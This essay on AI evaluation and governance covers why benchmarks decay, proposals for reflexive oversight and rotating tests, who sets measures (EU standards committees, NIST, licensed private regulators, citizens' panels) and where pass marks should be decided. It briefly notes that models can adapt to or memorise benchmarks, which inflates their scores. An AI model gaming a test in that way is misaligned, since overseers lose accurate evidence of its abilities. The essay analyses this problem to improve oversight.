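In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that better tests will not be enough. They accept that overseers need harder questions and secret test sets, but expect these to become less useful over time too. They think AI makes the problem worse because a developer can use a benchmark directly as a training goal. Volkswagen's engineers had to study the test and design a way around it, whereas a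 model can adapt to a test without anyone intending it to.

Gasser and colleagues would therefore have overseers regularly ask whether each measure still tracks what it is supposed to track. Their example is an online platform that judges its software by how long users stay. The software may learn that angry political posts keep people scrolling. Under their proposal, engineers, independent researchers and users would meet periodically to ask who was being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, instead of whether use had gone up. They call this "reflexive oversight" and see an early version in US guidance on medical devices that use AI, under which a company sets out in advance how it may change a device and how it will check each change.

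They also want several measures instead of a single score, so that an improvement in one cannot hide a decline in another. For a hiring tool, these might be how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its results hold up with different applicants. A supplier that raised the impact ratio by choosing people at random would do badly at identifying suitable candidates.

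Finally, Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation scheme expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. Overseers would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, leading systems scoring close together, evidence that models had been exposed to the test, or a gap between scores and results in real use. When a measure failed, they would study the reasons before replacing it. Gasser and colleagues take this idea from the management theorist Chris Argyris, who called it "double-loop learning". It involves questioning the assumptions that made people trust a benchmark that no longer works, as well as replacing it with a harder one.

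This would require bodies whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations, and several evaluators with different incentives. The essay uses the Hubble Space Telescope as an example of what can go wrong. Its main mirror was out of shape by just over two microns, about a fiftieth of the width of a hair. The instruments used to check it before launch were faulty, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

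OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is a good example of what Gasser and colleagues recommend. The company noticed that scores had almost stopped rising, investigated why, and published the faults it found in a test it had created. But the benchmark had been in use for only 18 months by then, so a two-year expiry date would have come too late.

### The costs of frequent revision

The proposal's main drawback is that people can no longer compare results over time. Suppose a benefits agency reports that it wrongly refused 5% of entitled claimants in 2026. It then adopts a better method and reports 7% for 2027. The agency may have got worse, or the new method may be finding mistakes that the old one missed. A legislator who wants to know whether last year's reforms worked cannot tell from the two figures. Voters would find it harder still, since they respond mainly to simple ratings.

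Revision also gives officials more discretion. A minister could declare a measure out of date when its results became embarrassing, and might have a plausible technical reason for doing so. The US Social Security Administration relaxed its target for disability claims after missing it, without an expiry date to prompt the change. If every measure lapsed automatically, such changes would be routine and attract less attention.

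An expiry date also causes a problem if the replacement is late, as the EU's standards for high-risk AI were. Companies that dislike a measure might even benefit from delaying its replacement. A legislature could avoid this by keeping the old measure in force, with a public warning about its faults, until the new one is ready.

Using several measures also has a drawback, since each side can quote the one that suits it, as Amsterdam and its critics could have done. Gasser and colleagues accept that someone still has to use judgement. Their proposal would help a voter less than an auditor or a regulator with time to study the figures.

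On the other hand, leaving a measure unchanged preserves comparisons that may no longer mean much. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to National Law Review, but PolicyRisk reports that the reviews don't start until January 2027. The limit will remain at 10²⁶ until the legislature acts, even if many capable models fall below it.

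### Changing the test without changing what it measures

Overseers can often change a test without losing the ability to compare results if they keep measuring the same thing. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU kept its laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for new diesel cars. From 2017 it also required tests on public roads, where a car could at first emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. Both tests measured nitrogen oxides in milligrams per kilometre, so anyone could compare the results.

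Ability has no natural unit like the milligram, but statisticians can link one test to another if some models take both. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* does this with a method called item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In its simplest form:

expected share of tasks solved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is two units above a benchmark's difficulty should solve about 88% of the tasks. If testers replace the benchmark with one that is a unit harder, the same model should solve about 73%. The model's ability would not have changed, but someone who saw only the two scores might think it had got worse.

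The link between old and new scores is reliable only if the old test is. Suppose five chatbots average 85% on an agency's old questions and 75% on its new ones, so the agency adds ten points to later scores to make them comparable with earlier ones. If the chatbots had memorised some of the old answers and would otherwise have averaged 78%, the agency should have added only three points. Every later chatbot would look seven points too good compared with an earlier one that had not seen the answers. The agency therefore needs to change its questions before they leak, and to keep some of them secret so that it can use them in both the old and new tests.

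This approach suits many decision systems. An agency could define its error rate as the share of entitled people it refuses, keep that definition for ten years, and have officials re-examine a fresh random sample of claims each year. Staff could not prepare for the check because they would not know which claims officials would choose. Such a measure should decay much more slowly than a published list of questions, although Gasser and colleagues treat decay as inevitable for any measure under enough pressure.

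Sometimes the definition is at fault, as it was with the surgeons. Counting deaths after surgery more accurately would still have left out the patients whom surgeons turned away. Overseers then have to change the definition and accept a break in the figures, though they can reduce the disruption by publishing both the old and new measures for a few years.

Laws that use computing power as a measure differ in how easily they can adapt. The EU's legal definition depends on whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and training it with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it does. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission can change this threshold as technology develops, add benchmarks, or designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can therefore replace the test without changing the definition. In California, the number is part of the definition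 of a frontier model, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations does not qualify, whatever its capabilities.

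## Who should decide what is measured?

Elected bodies should decide what a measure is meant to capture and how bad a result must be before someone has to act, but they can leave most of the counting to specialists. At present, AI companies, standards committees and government laboratories make many decisions of both kinds, and few voters have heard of the committees or the laboratories. A common measure makes this more serious, because one choice then applies everywhere. Suppose suppliers of hiring software persuade a country to count every applicant graded "good" or better as "selected". In the earlier example of a tool that grades 1,000 applicants, that choice alone raised the impact ratio for older people from 0.75 to 0.92. Employers would find the rules on age discrimination easier to meet, even though no legislator had voted to weaken them.

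### Tests that companies write for themselves

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI companies' tests draw on the authority of technical standards without justification. (Jacobs also co-wrote the criticism of teacher ratings in The Regulatory Review.) A technical standard gets its authority from how it is written. Specialists meet, manufacturers and users raise objections, and a recognised body publishes what they can agree on. Inspectors then test products against the standard.

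In AI, the test usually comes before the standard and takes its place. A company designs a test of political bias, for example, runs it on its own model and publishes the score, although nobody outside the company has agreed that the test measures bias. Abdu and Jacobs cite OpenAI, which described itself as "leading the way in safety" and pointed to its own work on child protection, bias and elections. They think writing such tests makes AI engineers look like experts on children or elections. A company can also pick the tests that suit it, because there are many and little agreement about which to use.

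The best reply is that standards bodies have similar faults. Abdu and Jacobs accept that industry has had an outsized role in them too, and that large firms sometimes push for complicated standards to keep out competitors. Consensus is also slow, as the EU found when it had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. A company's test is at least available now, and if the company publishes the questions, its critics can rerun the test within days. Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, but people often learn what to standardise by trying imperfect tests. For example, American accountants made warehouse inspections standard only after auditors had missed the fraud at McKesson & Robbins.

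This reply justifies using a company's test as evidence, but not making it the official criterion. Illinois will soon audit AI developers partly against danger thresholds that the developers set themselves, so a company's choice becomes part of the rule without voters having a say in it.

Abdu and Jacobs are less convincing about motives. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. It could equally be an argument for making regulation work, and by 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory outside tests.

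### Who gains from a ranking

Branford and Kraft have a broader objection. They think benchmarks give power to whoever creates the popular ones, because those benchmarks determine which work counts as progress. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces of oppression", and find four of them in AI benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to raise scores on shared tests, but mostly it is rich companies that can turn the improvements into products.
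- **Marginalisation:** people who work on less common languages get little recognition, because most popular benchmarks for language models test only English.
- **Powerlessness:** users and most researchers have to accept scores whose terms they cannot change.
- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's idea of a good answer becomes the norm for everyone.

Kraft and two colleagues had earlier examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. Branford and Kraft also point to research on "toxic" language, much of which relied on a single scoring tool, Google's Perspective API. They do not blame most researchers, whose individual decisions are usually reasonable, but they call the result an "avoidable" injustice because the largest laboratories could change the system and have not.

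However, benchmarks have helped people with little power. Gender Shades was only a small research project, but it led IBM to update its product. A little-known laboratory can use a respected benchmark to show that its model is as good as a famous one. Without a benchmark, customers might trust the bigger name. "Oppression" is also a strong word for the career problems of well-qualified researchers. It fits better when a biased benchmark helps to sell a system that then rejects job applicants.

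Branford and Kraft want evaluation to be local, specific to each use and repeated regularly, and they want regulators to provide places where affected people can contest it. They accept that science needs some shared standards. Cities could combine the two by publishing the same few counts for their welfare models and adding tests their own residents ask for.

### European standards committees

The EU has given much of this work to JTC 21, the committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. It is hard to find out who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched the internet, mainly LinkedIn, for people who said they took part, and found 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

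| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

In response, the European Commission (2025) said there were more than 200 experts and agreed that most came from industry, which it called a "functional feature" of technical work. The committee then ran its own survey. According to the Commission's later reply to the European Ombudsman, the survey showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

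The membership may have changed, or some consultants may have described themselves as independent. The campaigners' count is also inconclusive. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the count missed 57 of them, and the true share from companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%. The Commission could not check, because the membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. When a parliament delegates a decision, it should be able to find out who is making it.

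A headcount may also understate the influence of large companies. A multinational can join several national delegations through its local offices. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Drafting often starts with an empty page, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. National bodies vote on the final standards, and Euronews (2025) reports that the campaigners put the corporate share of AI experts at 56% in France's body and 58% in the Dutch one.

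Consumer groups and trade unions take part in standard-setting, and an association for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. The EU gives the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but this money has to cover work on standards of every kind. Most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time it takes.

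Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made the committee's work more public. In *James Elliott* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked for free copies of four standards. The court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in releasing them because people should be able to read the law.

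The Commission accepts both rulings but maintains that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On that view, the quality management standard became law in October 2026, while the drafts on bias and accuracy are still private documents. Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry but cannot see the minutes that would show which compromises the committee had already made. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the European Commission's reply (2026).

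Elected politicians have little control over the result. The European Parliament or a national government can formally object to a listed standard, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has used its own powers to reject an international standard on AI management as a way to meet the Act's quality-management rules, because the standard defines "risk" differently from the Act.

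But in its checklist, the Commission also tells standards writers to avoid interpreting legal requirements. That is difficult when the law requires risk to be "acceptable" without explaining what that means. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer such political questions.

### Government laboratories

A public laboratory is easier to hold to account than a private committee. NIST, for example, is part of the US Commerce Department, and Congress funds it and can question its director. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, but others often adopt its methods.

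NIST's agenda changes with the administration. NIST gained an AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Abdu and Jacobs note that the administration's AI Action Plan, published the next month, called for the US to promote approaches abroad that "reflect American values". The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Such changes can also happen without an election. The British government, in office since 2024, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

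NIST's methods seem to have changed less than the subjects it studies. Its 2026 report on the statistics of benchmarks explains how to calculate a margin of error, and the formula would be the same under any president. A change of subject is harder for outsiders to notice than a bad formula. If NIST stopped comparing error rates between racial groups, everything it still published could be correct, and a member of Congress would have to notice that the comparison was missing.

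An elected government is entitled to change what its laboratories work on, and a laboratory that ignored elections would be working without voters' consent. But a government might stop measuring whatever embarrasses it. Countries try to protect their statistics offices with fixed terms of office and publication dates set in advance, but such protection has limits. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day it published weak employment figures.

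Congress could give NIST a short list of measures to publish every year, such as error rates by age, sex and race for the systems that federal agencies use. Each administration could add measures, but it would need a new law to drop one from the list. NIST would still choose the methods.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a system between government regulation and self-regulation. Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2021 proposal for governments to monitor AI. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, was advising OpenAI when they wrote the paper. Both disclose their ties to these companies, which such a system would regulate.

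They share some of the campaigners' doubts about standards committees. They paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards from the international body ISO, under a licence that barred them from sharing copies. They also consider technical standards "simply inappropriate" for regulating discrimination, which courts judge by weighing evidence and context.

Their alternative works like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or as a principle, such as no unjustified disadvantage for protected groups.
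2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence by showing that their methods work.
3. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government keeps checking the outcomes, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

The regulators could use different methods. For face recognition, one might check whether the training data represents the population, another might test the system in use, and a third might ask panels of ordinary people to judge the system's results. A government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

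The government would still need a common measure to judge the regulators. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that protection. If the government cannot measure the protection, the licence cannot guarantee it, and companies can hire whichever regulator asks least of them.

Suppose two private regulators each oversee 50 employers that use hiring software. One reports an average impact ratio of 0.90 for older applicants and counts everyone graded "good" as selected. The other reports 0.82 but counts only people who got an interview. A minister who wanted to revoke the worse regulator's licence could not tell which one was worse. Even with a shared definition, the first might look better only because it turned away careless employers, much as surgeons could improve their death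 rates by turning away very ill patients.

Stating the outcome as a principle still leaves somebody to decide whether a regulator has met it. Hadfield and Clark recognise how important this decision is. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which no government formally oversaw before the financial crisis of 2008, and the underfunded supervision of Boeing before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

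California's new law on independent verifiers resembles Hadfield and Clark's model, but it neither requires developers to hire a verifier nor sets an outcome for verifiers to achieve. In Hadfield and Clark's model, the required outcome is the link between the private regulators and the voters.

### Citizens and affected communities

Members of the public could also choose measures directly. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe six "Democracy Levels", which show how much power an organisation has handed over. They mostly have in mind groups of citizens chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before deciding. Applied to the pass mark for a hiring tool, the levels might look like this:

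| Level | How the pass mark is set |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator decides alone |
| 1 | A citizens' panel advises, and the regulator decides |
| 2 | The panel writes the pass mark, which applies unless the regulator vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | The panel's decision is binding |
| 4 | A binding panel meets automatically, for example whenever a new kind of tool goes on sale |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such panels meet |

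Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for sharing power where a decision has serious effects that people cannot easily avoid, as it does for benefit claimants and many job applicants. But a body at a high level is not necessarily representative. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 because its decisions about individual posts are binding, but it was not designed to represent Meta's users. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative but only advise the company.

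British citizens have helped choose what matters in an AI system. In 2019 researchers working with the UK's data protection regulator held two citizens' juries, each with 18 members, over five days. The jurors had to choose between very accurate systems that could not explain their decisions and less accurate ones that could. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but for hiring and criminal justice they thought explanations were at least as important. The regulator drew on their views in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, where it told organisations to take the context into account. The juries were too small to represent the country, but they gave a good reason not to rank every system by accuracy alone.

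In another exercise, lay people chose the tests themselves. For *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to examine a widely used system for detecting toxic comments. Each person rated a small number of comments. Software then estimated how they would rate thousands more and showed where they were likely to disagree with the system, so that they could investigate and write a report. The participants found faults that experts already knew about, and some that had received less attention, such as veiled insults that the system missed and reclaimed slurs that it wrongly flagged. But this was a research trial, and nobody who controlled the system had to act on the reports.

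A larger exercise had more effect on a product. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic trained a research model on the result and found it less biased across nine social categories than a model trained on the company's own principles, and about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues place this exercise at about level 1, since the company decided what to do with the answers. Anthropic also chose the tests used to judge how well the public's principles worked.

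An exercise is not democratic just because many people take part. Volunteers on LMArena vote without discussing what makes one answer better than another, and Branford and Kraft relay the criticism that companies use the volunteers' votes as free labour.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the people affected agree on metrics and thresholds before development begins. This would make it harder for a developer to claim, after seeing a score of 0.78, that 0.75 was always enough. The paper also proposes letting people decide first whether to build the system at all, which is what Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted.

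The voting method also matters. If a panel chose ten measures by majority vote, the majority could pick all ten. Bachmann and colleagues discuss proportional methods, under which a group with 20% of the votes should be able to influence at least 20% of the decisions. Disabled applicants with that share could then choose two of the ten measures. The proposal is theoretical, and Bachmann and colleagues have not tried it on a real system.

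### What a legislature can delegate

Specialists can notice flaws in a measure that a parliament or a citizens' panel could easily miss. A statistician would see that New York's scoring rate is of little use for judging an employer that interviews only the top few applicants. But statisticians have no special knowledge of how many innocent claimants a city should investigate to catch one more cheat. The people who may be investigated, and those who pay for the benefits, have a better claim to decide that.

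British drink-driving law separates political decisions from technical ones fairly well. In 1967 Parliament set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and scientists work out how to measure it. Scotland lowered its limit to 50 milligrams in 2014, while England kept 80. A driver with 65 milligrams is therefore within the limit in Carlisle but over it a few miles north in Gretna, although laboratories in both countries could use the same blood test.

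The four parts of a measurement standard for AI could be divided in a similar way.

| Part | Who could decide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The legislature chooses what to count and which groups to compare, and a regulator adds detail | Definitions in statutes go out of date |
| Procedure | A technical body that publishes its drafts and its members' employers | Technical choices can greatly change the result |
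| Form of reporting | The legislature lists the minimum figures, and a regulator sets the format | Reporting costs money and may reveal trade secrets |
| Pass mark | The legislature, or a regulator whose figure it can reject | Legislators are slow and open to lobbying |

Procedure is the easiest of these to delegate, but it still needs oversight. In the earlier example, pooling two employers' data raised a small employer's impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.95. A technical body could therefore test each proposed method on the same old records and publish the results before choosing one. Legislators could then see whether a method made nearly every employer look fair, without having to understand the statistics.

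The hardest question is who should set the pass mark. One argument for leaving it to a regulator is that a pass mark written into law can only be changed by a new law, as is the case with California's computing limit for frontier models. Legislators can also give in to lobbying, as Congress arguably did in 1971 when it let companies choose how to account for a tax credit. A regulator could set different pass marks for systems used in exam marking and in policing, and correct them when they turned out to be wrong.

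The choice of pass mark determines who bears the harm, and voters cannot remove members of a standards committee as they can legislators. A regulator that depends on industry for information may come to see industry's preferred figure as the only practical one.

The EU already has a compromise for the AI Act's computing threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but the European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. Parliament cannot veto harmonised standards. If its members dislike how a standard measures bias in hiring software, they can only object and leave the Commission to decide.
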